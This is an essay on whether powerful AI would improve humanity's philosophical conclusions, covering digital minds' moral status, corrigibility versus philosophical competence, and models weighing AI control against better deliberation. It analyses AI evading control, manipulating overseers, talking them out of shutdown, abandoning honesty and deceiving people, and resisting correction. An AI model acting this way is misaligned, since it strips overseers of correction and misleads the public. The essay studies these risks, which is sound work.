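# Would powerful AI make the endpoint of human philosophical deliberation better or worse?

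## What the question asks

People's views on ethics, consciousness and rational choice have changed a great deal and may change much more before they settle. Part of the change comes from philosophical deliberation, in which people weigh arguments, examples and evidence on questions with no agreed test for the right answer. Powerful AI will probably contribute by supplying arguments, answering questions and advising decision-makers. Philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether it would make people's final conclusions better or worse, partly because they interpret the question differently.

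For example, a society might have to decide whether digital minds have moral status, that is, whether their interests count for their own sake. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts an AI system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five observable traits, which include stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. Based on likely consumer demand and trends in chip production, he concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% interval that spans several orders of magnitude. In his median case, most of them are virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. He leaves open whether any of these systems feels anything.

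The society would probably ask AI systems for advice, and those systems might be among the beings whose status is in doubt. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe two commercial pressures on what such systems say about themselves. Customers who want companions will reward companies for AI that acts as if it had feelings. Developers who want to avoid complications benefit from training systems to deny that they are sentient, or to express a preference for servitude, whatever the truth. The systems' reports about themselves are therefore weak evidence either way.

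*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) lists some of the harms that could follow if the society wrongly decides that the systems are conscious: people may feel bound to let a system opt out of its work, and political rights for AI could rule out the intrusive monitoring and deceptive tests that help to keep it safe. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) adds that operators might hesitate to shut down a malfunctioning system in an emergency, and that society would divert money and attention from human welfare. Both papers argue that the mistake would be harmful, but neither measures how large the harms would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the opposite mistake, treating conscious systems as if they were not conscious, to the factory farming of chickens, which farmers breed for output in vast numbers and which have no say in the matter.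 A society could also be right that digital minds matter morally but wrong about how to treat them. Ordinary ideas about death do not obviously fit a being that can be copied and restored from stored data, and a rule of one vote per running copy would give most power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest.

If deliberation went well, people would hear the best arguments on each side from advisers whose makers had no stake in the answer. They would learn which facts about the systems matter under each theory of consciousness, and they would keep their laws open to amendment in the meantime. They might still reach the wrong answer, and another society could happen to reach the right one because its voters had grown fond of a popular companion product.

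### Deliberation and where it ends

Deliberation here means any reasoning by which people, alone or together, try to improve their views on philosophical questions. Its endpoint is either the views that a person or society would hold once further reflection no longer changed them, or the views on which they act irreversibly. A society can reach the second kind of endpoint without reaching the first. For example, if it erases every stored copy of an early generation of AI systems, it has acted irreversibly on its views about them, even if its citizens keep arguing and regret the decision a year later.

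A reflection procedure, such as a public inquiry, is a way of arriving at considered views that specifies who reflects and with what information, help, time and safeguards. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, has described a far more ambitious one, in which complete computer emulations of people live together in familiar, supportive surroundings where manipulators can't reach them, and an AI takes as its final goal whatever they would conclude. He thought it impractical to compute, and suggested that the AI could learn from actual people in the meantime. A critic answered that people who are in a situation may judge it better than people who reason about it from sheltered surroundings, and cited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding acceptable until he underwent it. Another participant replied that the sheltered reasoners could choose to have any experience they expected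 to improve their views, though this works only if they can tell in advance which experiences would do so.

The best-known account of how considered views take shape is the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. People begin with considered judgments, the ones they make when they are reasonably well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for general principles that would explain and extend those judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one of them, and they reach reflective equilibrium when their principles and judgments fit together. In the narrow version, people only make the opinions they started with more consistent. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles,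 the arguments for and against each, and background theories from fields such as psychology, and every judgment is open to revision.

An exchange about digital minds illustrates this adjustment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that deleting the last copy of an emulated person is wrong because it deprives the rest of society of irreplaceable knowledge and experience. Dai imagined two creatures living in separate computers with no contact between them, except that one can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. It never had access to the other's knowledge, so it loses nothing by doing this, and Aaronson's principle permits it. Dai took this as a reason to change the principle so that the creatures' own experiences count. The new principle then cast doubt on the judgment that saving a program and never running it again is harmless, because if the creatures inside would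 have had good lives, stopping the program deprives them of those lives. Dai added that he was very unsure about all of this.

Reflective equilibrium is a weaker condition than an endpoint, because a person in equilibrium today may lose it tomorrow on hearing a new argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could survey all the relevant principles, and he did not assume that only one equilibrium exists. A good fit among someone's views also doesn't show that they are right, and philosophers dispute what else would make an endpoint good.

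### Why the endpoint could outweigh present opinion

Opinions about digital minds currently affect few decisions, and later parliaments can reverse most of those decisions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that this may change within the lifetimes of people alive today. Values have changed through history partly because rulers died, could not control what the next generation believed, and could not build institutions that kept to their founders' aims. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work, could remove all of these limits. MacAskill imagines a dominant power that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, gives it control of the police and military robots, stores copies in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. He also expects most future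 beings to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers. A society that had settled on a wrong view of digital minds could then fill the world with minds that shared that view.

The decisions may also have very large effects. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how humanity could one day spread beyond Earth, and *For A Deep Reflection* points out that settlers who had set off a few centuries ago might have taken slavery with them. At that scale, disputes that now seem academic would have enormous consequences. Totalism, a view in population ethics, measures a world by the sum of everyone's welfare. Critical-level views instead add up how far each life's welfare is above or below some threshold. If the threshold is 1, a life with a welfare of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the world's value under totalism but subtracts 0.5 under the critical-level view, so a trillion such lives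 would be very good on the first view and very bad on the second.

MacAskill does not claim to be confident that events will take this course. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, but this is a judgment with no data series behind it. He answers the objection that history has never stopped changing by comparing it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but not that the end is near. Still, the endpoint can deserve attention if there is even a moderate chance that some large decisions will prove permanent, which is a much weaker premise than his. And whatever the forecast, a later change of policy comes too late for a digital mind that suffers through its whole existence.

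The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what matters. In Ord's three-phase strategy, quoted in *What is existential security*, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction or permanent ruin to a low level and keeps it there, then reflects, and only then sets about achieving its potential. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill has pictured ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. AI systems would supply arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people would keep the final judgment, at least at first. *For A Deep Reflection* says that AI could compress the work into a few years. It also reports that Ord never meant the idea as an exact plan.

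### Better or worse than what?

Dai raised the problem of baselines in a short post on what he calls human safety problems. He argued that many of the failures researchers fear in AI probably have counterparts in people, who may also go wrong when they meet unfamiliar situations or skilled manipulators. Designers therefore should not assume that the humans in charge are safe, and they have an opportunity to strengthen the safeguards people already have, including moral and philosophical reflection. One reader objected that reflection produces grand theories that call for mass killing, and that gut feeling stops them. Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of cases and give little guidance on questions such as whether one may switch off a game in which sentient creatures have evolved. He later suggested using instinct and reflection as checks on each other, which seems the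 more defensible position.

In the same post, Dai worries that AI might speed up some kinds of progress more than others. He uses the polynomial hierarchy from computer science, which sorts problems into levels of difficulty. Near the bottom are problems for which a proposed answer is quick to check. Several approaches to making AI aligned (making it try to do what people want) might speed up work on these problems most. If philosophy sits high in the hierarchy or outside it, understanding of what to aim for would fall behind the power to act. Dai says aligned AI could therefore push progress in a bad direction compared with a world with no AI, but still in a good direction compared with a world with only unaligned AI.

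Comparing a world with AI to one without it isolates what AI contributes. But reflection without AI can also go wrong. MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet defended slavery. The comparison is also strange for questions about digital minds, which would hardly arise in practice without AI.

A world that delays AI for several decades gets the same technology later, and the difference is what people have learned by then. The delay improves the endpoint if they use the time to find better ways of checking philosophical advice or to build institutions that can resist bad advice. Otherwise, they get the same AI advisers a generation later, after facing whatever other risks arose in the meantime. Whether anyone should try to arrange such a delay is a separate dispute.

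If AI escapes control, people may go on deliberating, but their conclusions will no longer decide what happens. MacAskill notes in the Forethought essay that calling this worse in the long run requires judging that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by people. Most readers will accept that judgement, and it sets an easy standard for any AI that stays under control to meet.

Suppose the advisers in the opening case were rewarded in training for pleasing users, and so lead the public to embrace charming AI companions as persons and ignore dull industrial systems that may be the ones that suffer. This result is worse than a world without AI, which has no such systems to mistreat. It is probably also worse than decades of delay, provided that the science of consciousness would have advanced in that time. But it may be much better than a world in which AI has slipped out of control,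 since people can still find the error and correct it. Someone who builds AI systems also needs to compare the designs within reach, because a design can be far better than a runaway system and still needlessly damage its users' judgment. Dai also asks for this comparison in the post.

### Speed, and whose endpoint it is

AI could bring people to their endpoint sooner without changing it. The claim that a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than a millennium of unassisted reflection relies on projections by MacAskill and Moorhouse. In their conservative scenario, total research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, and they think a century's worth of technological progress within ten years is more likely than not. Those figures concern research and technology, and they apply to ethics only if more philosophical work reliably produces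 better philosophy. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* gives a reason to doubt that it does: any step of reasoning may be mistaken, so a long chain of steps that nobody checks against experience is likely to go wrong.

Speed can still affect quality, because people sometimes have to decide before they have finished deliberating. Suppose AI made philosophical progress three times as fast and technological progress ten times as fast. People would do more philosophy each year than before, but if new technologies set the pace of decisions, they would do less than a third as much philosophy per decision. The endpoint in the practical sense would then be whatever they believed when they had to decide.

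A society's endpoint also differs from a person's. Daniels (2004) notes in *Reflective Equilibrium* that people can pursue equilibrium alone or in dialogue with others who seek agreement. Two citizens may each reach a stable, coherent view of digital minds and still flatly disagree, but the law must treat the systems in some definite way. MacAskill has suggested that a civilisation with unresolved disagreements might compromise by devoting different parts of itself to different values. AI could help individuals but harm the group. A tutor that helps each user make their starting opinions consistent may make individual views more coherent while moving people further apart. If everyone relied on a single adviser, it could produce agreement by spreading the same mistake. Shiller warns that because people form many beliefs in conversation with peers, the makers of digital minds may gain real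 influence over what a society thinks if those minds become everyday companions. Under a dictator, the only endpoint with practical force may be the dictator's own, and MacAskill adds that a dictator need never listen to an opposing view.

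## Why keeping control of AI does not settle it

Control here means people's continuing ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems. People can have that ability whatever they believe. A dictator whose AI systems carry out every order has kept control of them, but may still use them to serve a mistaken idea of what matters, and so can a democracy.

### Control, intent alignment and corrigibility

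Researchers hope to keep control of AI systems partly by giving them suitable dispositions, such as intent alignment. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is aligned in this sense if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he explains that the definition concerns an assistant's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. An aligned AI can also make moral errors, and it might build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, because it is unclear what counts as a motive in an AI system and even less clear what is included in "what you want".

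Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and leave its overseers in charge. In the narrowest sense, a corrigible AI does not resist its off switch. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word more broadly, for an AI that also keeps its overseers informed, helps them find mistakes in its design and helps them clarify their own preferences. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They formally define one variant, shutdown instructability, and show that an AI with this property shuts down appropriately, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming the user. Their description depends heavily on what counts as inappropriate influence, since an AI could talk its overseer out of pressing the off switch without disobeying any instruction.

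People can control an AI that has neither disposition, for instance by running a misaligned AI in a box secure enough that it can't do any damage.

The endpoint of human deliberation can be good or bad whether or not people keep control of AI. Suppose a parliament can switch off or retrain every system that advises it on digital minds. If it uses the advice to test its views, amends its laws as it learns, and arrives at a sound view that survives further reflection, it has reached a good endpoint. Another parliament with the same powers may become certain, early and wrongly, that only biological creatures can suffer. It orders its systems to shield citizens from arguments to the contrary and to create billions of minds for unpleasant work. The systems obey, and although they would stop if anyone told them to, nobody ever gives that order.

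People could still reach a good endpoint after losing control of AI, though nobody should count on it. In the usual picture, AI systems seize the data centres and pursue goals that no person chose, and any survivors believe whatever suits those goals. But a system that people could not switch off might happen to protect them from manipulation while they think, and then act on their conclusions. Those people would be lucky, and they could not repair the system if its behaviour changed. This also differs from handover, in which people choose to let AI systems do the reflecting and make the resulting decisions.

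### An obedient AI and a mistaken user

Christiano has called intent alignment one step towards the broader goal of letting people work out what they want without competition deciding for them. If people could build only AI systems with goals of their own, any group trying to keep up with its rivals would have to empower such systems anyway. The future would then follow whatever goals the most capable systems tend to have. Christiano thinks the answer to "what do we really want?" clearly shouldn't depend on which values are easiest to give an AI. Aligned AI would keep that question open for people to answer. He doesn't claim that it would answer the question, and he says it does not solve the problem of persuasion. When Dai pressed him on this, he replied that he wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, and was not hoping for one that eliminates moral error.

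He does expect an AI's misunderstandings of its overseers to shrink. In *Corrigibility* he argues that an AI with only a rough idea of its overseers' preferences can still tell that they would want that idea to become more accurate. It would therefore help them correct it, and would design successors more corrigible than itself. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a small stumble does no harm. But this process moves the AI toward the overseers' preferences, whatever those are. If the overseers have decided that digital minds cannot suffer, the AI becomes better at serving people who believe that.

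In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* (2025), Dai argues that people are rather weak at both strategy and philosophy, so a corrigible AI would often accept "correction" from people who are wrong about very important matters. An obedient AI acts on its user's errors and magnifies their effects. Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* starts from the premise that a good long-term future depends on correct answers to many hard philosophical questions. In the discussion of that essay, he says corrigible AI would lead to those answers only if its overseers cared about eventually getting philosophy right and someone had worked out how to stop AI from corrupting the overseers' values, whether by accident or on purpose. One participant thought strategy and policy work might deal with deliberate corruption, though he was very unsure.

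The 2025 essay adds that training an AI for obedience could damage its philosophical reasoning. Philosophers have not settled what values are, and complete loyalty to human wishes conflicts with some of the theories they are still considering. If moral realism is true, for example, some moral claims hold whatever anyone thinks, and an AI should perhaps act on them even when its users reject them. An AI that reasoned well would be uncertain which theory is right, and would therefore have some doubt about its loyalty. Training that penalises this doubt might push the AI towards whichever theory of ethics makes loyalty look safe, or teach it to hide its conclusions. Dai describes this as a recent realisation and is unsure how far to revise his views because of it. A commenter suggested dividing the work among systems that research philosophy but don't act on it, systems that plan on behalf of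 human institutions, and plain tools that follow instructions. This might remove the conflict from each system, but people would still have to judge the philosophical systems' conclusions.

A disobedient AI isn't obviously an improvement. If it overrules its users on the grounds that it reasons better than they do, things go well only if it does reason better, and people who can't check its philosophy can't check that either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to the complaint that safety researchers call an AI dangerous if it resists retraining and easily turned evil if it accepts it. The essay favors corrigibility, meaning AI that accepts correction, as researchers have for about a decade. In his interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms goes further and proposes training AI to defer to human control as its sole objective, with no moral values, because a goal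 such as making the world good gives an AI reasons to resist shutdown. If that worked, control would be more secure, and the quality of the endpoint would depend even more on the people in charge.

Christiano and Dai also read the word "want" differently. Christiano uses it for a hard-to-define idealisation of what a person wants, which allows for considerations that would completely change the person's mind. Dai pointed out that most readers take it to mean what someone currently thinks they want. Suppose a user asks for help in discovering her true values by a method that would lock her into a mistake. An aligned AI would help her do it on the everyday reading, but on Christiano's it should at least try to warn her, since she is mistaken about how she wants to deliberate. The idealised reading brings intent alignment much closer to a good endpoint, but it also makes alignment much harder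 to achieve, because the AI has to form a view about what she would think after better reflection.

In an exchange with Christiano about safety, Dai said that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety. Christiano replied that designers can choose who an AI is corrigible by, and that Dai's worries only suggest real-world humans may not be the best choice. The AI could instead answer to an idealised human, or to humans in some safe environment. He thought such a system could be produced by iterated amplification, his scheme for building stronger AI out of people working with many copies of a weaker one. Dai answered that some tension would remain even then, because idealised humans may not be perfectly safe and an AI built on an explicit understanding of how philosophy makes progress might be safer. He also thought that corrigibility conflicts with cooperation between AI systems.

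According to a comment under *Corrigibility*, if people can override any promise their AI makes, another AI can't trust the promise more than it trusts those people. This matters for deliberation because rival groups may need binding agreements, for example not to manipulate each other's members. A reply describes a hypothetical "treaty AI" that neither side can correct and that answers to a judiciary, but someone would still have to design the judiciary.

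Christiano's reply has a further problem that neither of them states in that exchange. An idealised overseer can't press a button, so the AI has to predict what that overseer would say. When the prediction contradicts the people actually in charge, the AI must disobey one or the other, and if it disobeys the people, they lose some control. Christiano warns in *Corrigibility* that if an AI serves its own inference about what its overseer would conclude on reflection, a slight error could turn the two into adversaries. Real people in sheltered surroundings could press the button, but they could still be wrong.

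### How one failure can cause the other

An AI outside human control could also shape what people believe. It might persuade people to win their cooperation, or to keep them from seeing anything wrong and trying to take back control. This persuasion could start before anyone noticed a loss of control. The overseers might keep all their formal powers while the AI determined how they wanted to use them.

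Bad deliberation can also lead to a loss of control. A society that wrongly concluded that its AI systems were conscious might give them rights that rule out monitoring, a harm that *From cacophony to hierarchy* lists. People might also ask a perfectly obedient AI to stop obeying them, for instance by telling it to enforce their present moral code against any later attempt to change it. The AI's own reasoning could have the same effect. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith imagines an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that this commitment is misguided, and begins deceiving people.

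### What bad deliberation might cost

In a 2021 exchange, Dai asked Christiano what fraction of all potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate correctly. He had in mind people who never give up a bad idea, or who are skillfully persuaded of one and then ask their AI systems to lock it in. Dai's own guess was "easily" over 50%. Christiano guessed that people would lose about 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10% from hard ones. He thought that the ability to lock in a poor view accounted for most of the easy losses, and he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible.

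They disagreed mainly about whether people recover from bad ideas. Dai argued that beliefs work partly as social signals, like clothes, so standards of reasoning drift as fashions do. He thought competition between societies had so far rewarded groups that happened to find good standards, and he saw nothing that would take its place if competition eased. Christiano saw little evidence that such backsliding tends to be permanent. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence that it does, but pointed to a decline in public debate that he had seen around him.

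Both sets of figures are guesses about bad deliberation in general, including mistakes people would make without AI. They therefore do not estimate AI's net effect, which could raise or lower the loss. Dai came closer to estimating AI's own contribution in an earlier exchange. He put the existential risk from well-motivated AI corrupting human values at above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within twenty years of subjective time, and thought it comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI. Christiano thought work on the problem was perhaps a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment. Neither derived these numbers from data.

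A simple, illustrative calculation shows how such guesses affect the expected value of the future. Let 1 be the value of the best future people could achieve, and let *c* be the probability that they keep control. If they keep it, bad deliberation reduces the value by a share *d*, and if they lose it, the future is worth nothing. The expected value is then *c*(1−*d*). For *d*, 0.2 is the sum of Christiano's two guesses and 0.5 is the bottom of Dai's range. The values of *c* are invented.

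| Starting point | Expected value | If *c* rises by 0.1 | If *d* falls by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.8, *d* = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| *c* = 0.8, *d* = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| *c* = 0.5, *d* = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

With an 80% chance of keeping control, the two improvements are worth the same on Christiano's figure, and better deliberation is worth more on Dai's. A small rise in *c* adds value in proportion to 1−*d*, and an equal fall in *d* adds value in proportion to *c*, so better deliberation is worth more whenever *c* is greater than 1−*d*. The last row suggests that someone who thinks people will probably lose control should usually work on control first.

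Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a model of the same form, in which the value of the future is the chance of surviving multiplied by how well things go if we survive. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill illustrates it with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would add 2 percentage points, and making the future as good as possible would add 72. His 10% reflects everything that might keep a surviving civilisation from doing well, so it isn't an estimate of 1−*d*. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* points out that even if failure is worth nothing, a project's value depends on how much it improves the future that follows success, as well as on how much it raises the chance of success.

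The calculation depends on several questionable assumptions. One is that a future outside human control is worth nothing. If it were worth 0.2 and *d* were 0.5, raising *c* by 0.1 would add only 0.03. If it contained so much suffering that it was worth −0.5, the same increase would add 0.10, more than the 0.08 from better deliberation. MacAskill's model in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* avoids part of this difficulty by defining failure to survive to include anything that soon locks in a future of near-zero value. But under that definition, a permanent and disastrous choice by people in full control of their AI would also count as a failure to survive.

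*c* and *d* also probably don't vary independently. If Dai is right about obedience, some ways of securing control make deliberation worse. A measure that raises *c* from 0.8 to 0.9 but also raises *d* from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces the expected value slightly, from 0.64 to 0.63. If *d* starts at 0.5, the same increases reduce it from 0.40 to 0.36. Other measures, such as a reliable test for manipulation, could improve both numbers, since the test would protect overseers as well as voters.

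Equal steps may also take different amounts of effort. MacAskill thinks that improving the future if we survive is the larger and more neglected problem, but probably the less tractable one. If lowering *d* by 0.1 took twice as much effort as raising *c* by 0.1, working on control would achieve more for the same effort, even at *d* = 0.5.

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect such a difference. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to recognise that some of the worst things a rogue AI could do, such as killing all humans, escaping onto other computers and lying about its motives, are unacceptable. Developers can therefore test and train against them while ethics remains unsettled. Carlsmith also thinks the stakes are generally higher with rogue AI, because a successful one causes a catastrophe that people can't undo, whereas people often get philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe.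 Philosophical mistakes become existential only if they set people more permanently on the wrong path. He would therefore first build AI systems that don't go rogue, then use them to work out how to handle the questions that need finer judgment. Dai replied by asking what happens if AI becomes better than people at most things while its philosophy still lags or is distorted. He thought it would probably be too late to pause by then.

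Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. Brainwashing is easy to recognise, but emotional rhetoric is a harder case, and an AI that can predict its listeners' reactions will face harder cases still. It can't always ask them for guidance, because it may know that rewording the question would reverse their answer. He worries that people can't leave this problem to later AI systems, because the systems they would use for the research could already be manipulating them.

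## What would make one endpoint better than another

Two parliaments could keep full control of their AI systems, deliberate about digital minds with equal care, and reach opposite views. Whether one reached the better endpoint depends on what makes a view about value correct. Moral realists, idealising subjectivists and people who reject both positions disagree about this, so they also disagree about what it would take for AI to help.

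### The truth as the standard

Under moral realism, the better endpoint is the one nearer the truth. A society could reflect for a thousand years, agree on everything, and still be wrong. AI helps if it reaches its conclusions because of considerations that bear on whether they are true, and not because users reward them. If an AI persuades most philosophers that digital minds have moral status, for example, a realist will want to know whether the same system could have persuaded them of the opposite. If it could, their agreement is evidence that the system is persuasive but little evidence that digital minds have moral status.

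Judging endpoints only by how close they are to the truth sets few limits on how people may be brought there. An AI that tricked someone into giving up a false moral belief would have brought them closer to the truth. A realist who objects to the trick needs another reason, such as that people who don't understand why their view is right are likely to be tricked out of it later.

Developers could give an AI the goal of following the true moral theory without knowing which theory that is. Dale and Saad (2024) discuss this option in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. The AI would then have to do the moral theorising. They note that what people want is an easier target, because social scientists have established ways of measuring preferences, while many moral concepts are hard to measure or to express in formal terms. But they add that an easier target isn't necessarily the right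 one.

### What an idealised person would value

According to idealising subjectivism, you should value what an idealised version of you would value. The idealised version's attitudes make things valuable for you, rather than reflecting an independent truth.

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) traces how philosophers arrived at views of this kind about a person's own good. The simplest proposal is that something is good for me if I desire it. This fails when I want a drug without knowing its long-term effects on me. An improved version appeals to what I would desire if I were fully informed, able to understand the information, and rational about means and ends. But that person might be very unlike me. If an uneducated labourer's informed self enjoys proving theorems and wants a hard mathematical problem, that desire is little evidence of what would be good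 for the labourer. Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self, considering the actual person's situation, "would want himself to want, or to pursue".

Shemmer points out that the informed self has to adjust his own desires to suit someone in different circumstances, and that Railton doesn't supply the standards for doing so. If we require the informed self to be benevolent, the definition becomes circular, because being benevolent means promoting the other person's good.

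Coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies a similar idea to AI. An AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that they would want the same things.

By this standard, AI can help by correcting mistakes of fact. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no feelings. Correcting facts isn't enough when people's attitudes conflict. A woman may support a cause passionately because she wants to impress a friend, or a man may feel malice towards a colleague and wish that he didn't. An AI that tries to work out what these people "really" value has to decide which of their attitudes should take priority. Carlsmith suspects that idealising subjectivism is appealing partly because of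 the easy cases, in which people only need better information about how to get what they already want.

An AI could also meet the standard by changing what a person values. If a man uses an AI companion for years and comes to value spending time with it above everything else, his idealised self may value that too. A subjectivist who wants to call this a corruption of the man's values has to idealise him as he was before he bought the product.

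### Objections to idealisation

David Enoch asked why subjectivists idealise, appealing to what people would want if they were better informed rather than to what they actually want. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out Enoch's argument, which compares desires to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check the watch's batteries, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would be nothing to fix. Similarly, if a person's desires make things valuable, it is unclear why better-informed desires should count for more. Enoch suspects that subjectivists idealise to get plausible answers from an otherwise hopeless theory, though he exempts those who openly propose to revise our ordinary thinking about value.

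Sobel replies that information shows people what their options would really be like. Testers who want to find out which ice cream someone likes best might cleanse her palate between samples and vary the order, and they can do this without any idea of which flavour should win. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it is. Enoch has since answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply suits questions about what would be good for the person choosing, which is the case he set out to defend. It helps less with digital minds, because a legislator could know what every policy would be like for everyone it affects and still not know how to weigh the interests of digital minds against those of people.

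Full information may be impossible even when the question is only what is good for one person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. In one of his examples, an adviser has to know what every possible first kiss would be like, but she can't find out by trying them because only one kiss can be her first. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of all the lives a person might lead. According to Shemmer, both argue that comparing those lives would mean occupying conflicting points of view at once. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that Rosati also thinks a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Someone who learns what her informed self wants for her may object that this self isn't really her.

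An AI might model thousands of possible lives in far more detail than any person could, but it would still need a way to rank them. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of the 1994 argument, considers an adviser who lives each life and then forgets it before starting the next. Her verdicts may contradict each other. Gwern replies that we should stop demanding a judge who never errs, since one can construct cases that would defeat any moral system. A commenter adds that some lives may be neither better nor worse than each other, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. A theory could also require the adviser to know less. Murphy (1999) notes that the philosopher Richard Brandt required only knowledge of established facts. These replies are reasonable, but they leave an AI adviser with several defensible rankings, whereas the original theory was supposed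 to produce one.

Carlsmith has called idealising subjectivism something like his best guess about the nature of value, but he has three worries about it, one of which is circularity. Brainwashing also changes what a person values, so the subjectivist must say which changes count as idealising. If that depends on the person's present attitudes, she may be as torn about procedures as about everything else, and she can never be mistaken about the procedure she prefers, even if it would make her permanently ignorant. If it depends on her idealised attitudes, we first need to know how to idealise those. Requiring only that a procedure be endorsed by the person it produces is too easy a test, because anyone able to brainwash Carlsmith into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

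Carlsmith worries about indeterminacy because even full information may not lead to a single result. Facts alone don't tell people how to resolve a conflict between two things they value for their own sake, and the order in which people learn the facts may affect what they conclude. There is also no obvious point at which to stop deliberating. If ten copies of Carlsmith thinking for a thousand years would be a good guide, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years might be better. He allows that all reasonable procedures might converge but treats this as a hope.

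*Whose expected value?* proposes a rule that runs into the same difficulty. To compare two policies, a person should estimate how much good an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would expect each to do, and judge that the policy with the higher estimate has the higher expected value. The essay concedes that there is probably no uniquely correct way to specify the ideal reasoner, and that this may make people's own expectations less definite. An AI that advised people by this rule would have to choose a specification for them or tell them that the choice was open.

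Carlsmith's third worry is passivity. Suppose the good is whatever you would believe to be good if you had full information, and you then get full information. If you ask whether pleasure is good, the answer is whatever you now believe, which is what you were trying to decide. At some point you have to choose, and you can't settle the choice by forecasting it. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. The friend could do the same if an AI predicted his idealised values with perfect accuracy.

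### Preferring a procedure without a final standard

For these reasons, Carlsmith prefers to treat hypothetical selves as advisers without final authority. He imagines a ghostly copy of himself that builds a civilisation outside the world, tries out new kinds of mind under the supervision of other copies, and reports what it has come to value. He would defer to the copies at first, but less readily as they became harder to understand.

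Someone who rejects both realism and idealising subjectivism can take a similar attitude. She may want to hear the best case against her views before she votes, without thinking that deliberation leads to a correct answer or a true self. For her, AI helps if it makes her preferred procedures easier to follow, and does harm if it removes them or hides the alternatives. But if AI also shapes which procedures she prefers, she has less ground for complaint than a realist, because she can't say that she has missed the truth.

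### One person, two idealisations

Suppose a legislator has to vote on a plan to create a billion simple digital minds and, unrealistically, knows all the relevant facts. Each mind would have a lifetime welfare of 0.5 units, and the plan would reduce existing people's total welfare by 100 million units. She believes that adding a life worth living always makes the world better in proportion to that life's welfare. She also believes that it is wrong to make people worse off in order to create a vast number of lives barely worth living.

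These convictions conflict, and full information doesn't settle which she should revise. One way of idealising her gives most weight to simple general principles and leads her to totalism. On that view, the plan adds 500 million units and subtracts 100 million, making the world 400 million better. Another gives most weight to her firm judgments about cases and leads her to a critical-level view with a threshold of 1. Each new life then counts as −0.5, and the plan makes the world 600 million worse. She reasons calmly and consistently under both procedures. Each of the resulting selves understands the other's reasoning and would choose its own procedure again.

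Now suppose that her AI adviser favours simple principles because its trainers did, and she votes for the plan. If totalism is false, a realist can say that the AI distorted her view. A subjectivist who accepts both idealisations can't say that she reached a worse endpoint than she otherwise would have, but can object to how she reached it. If the adviser concealed that her vote depended on how much weight she gave to simplicity, it made a decision for her that she should have made herself.

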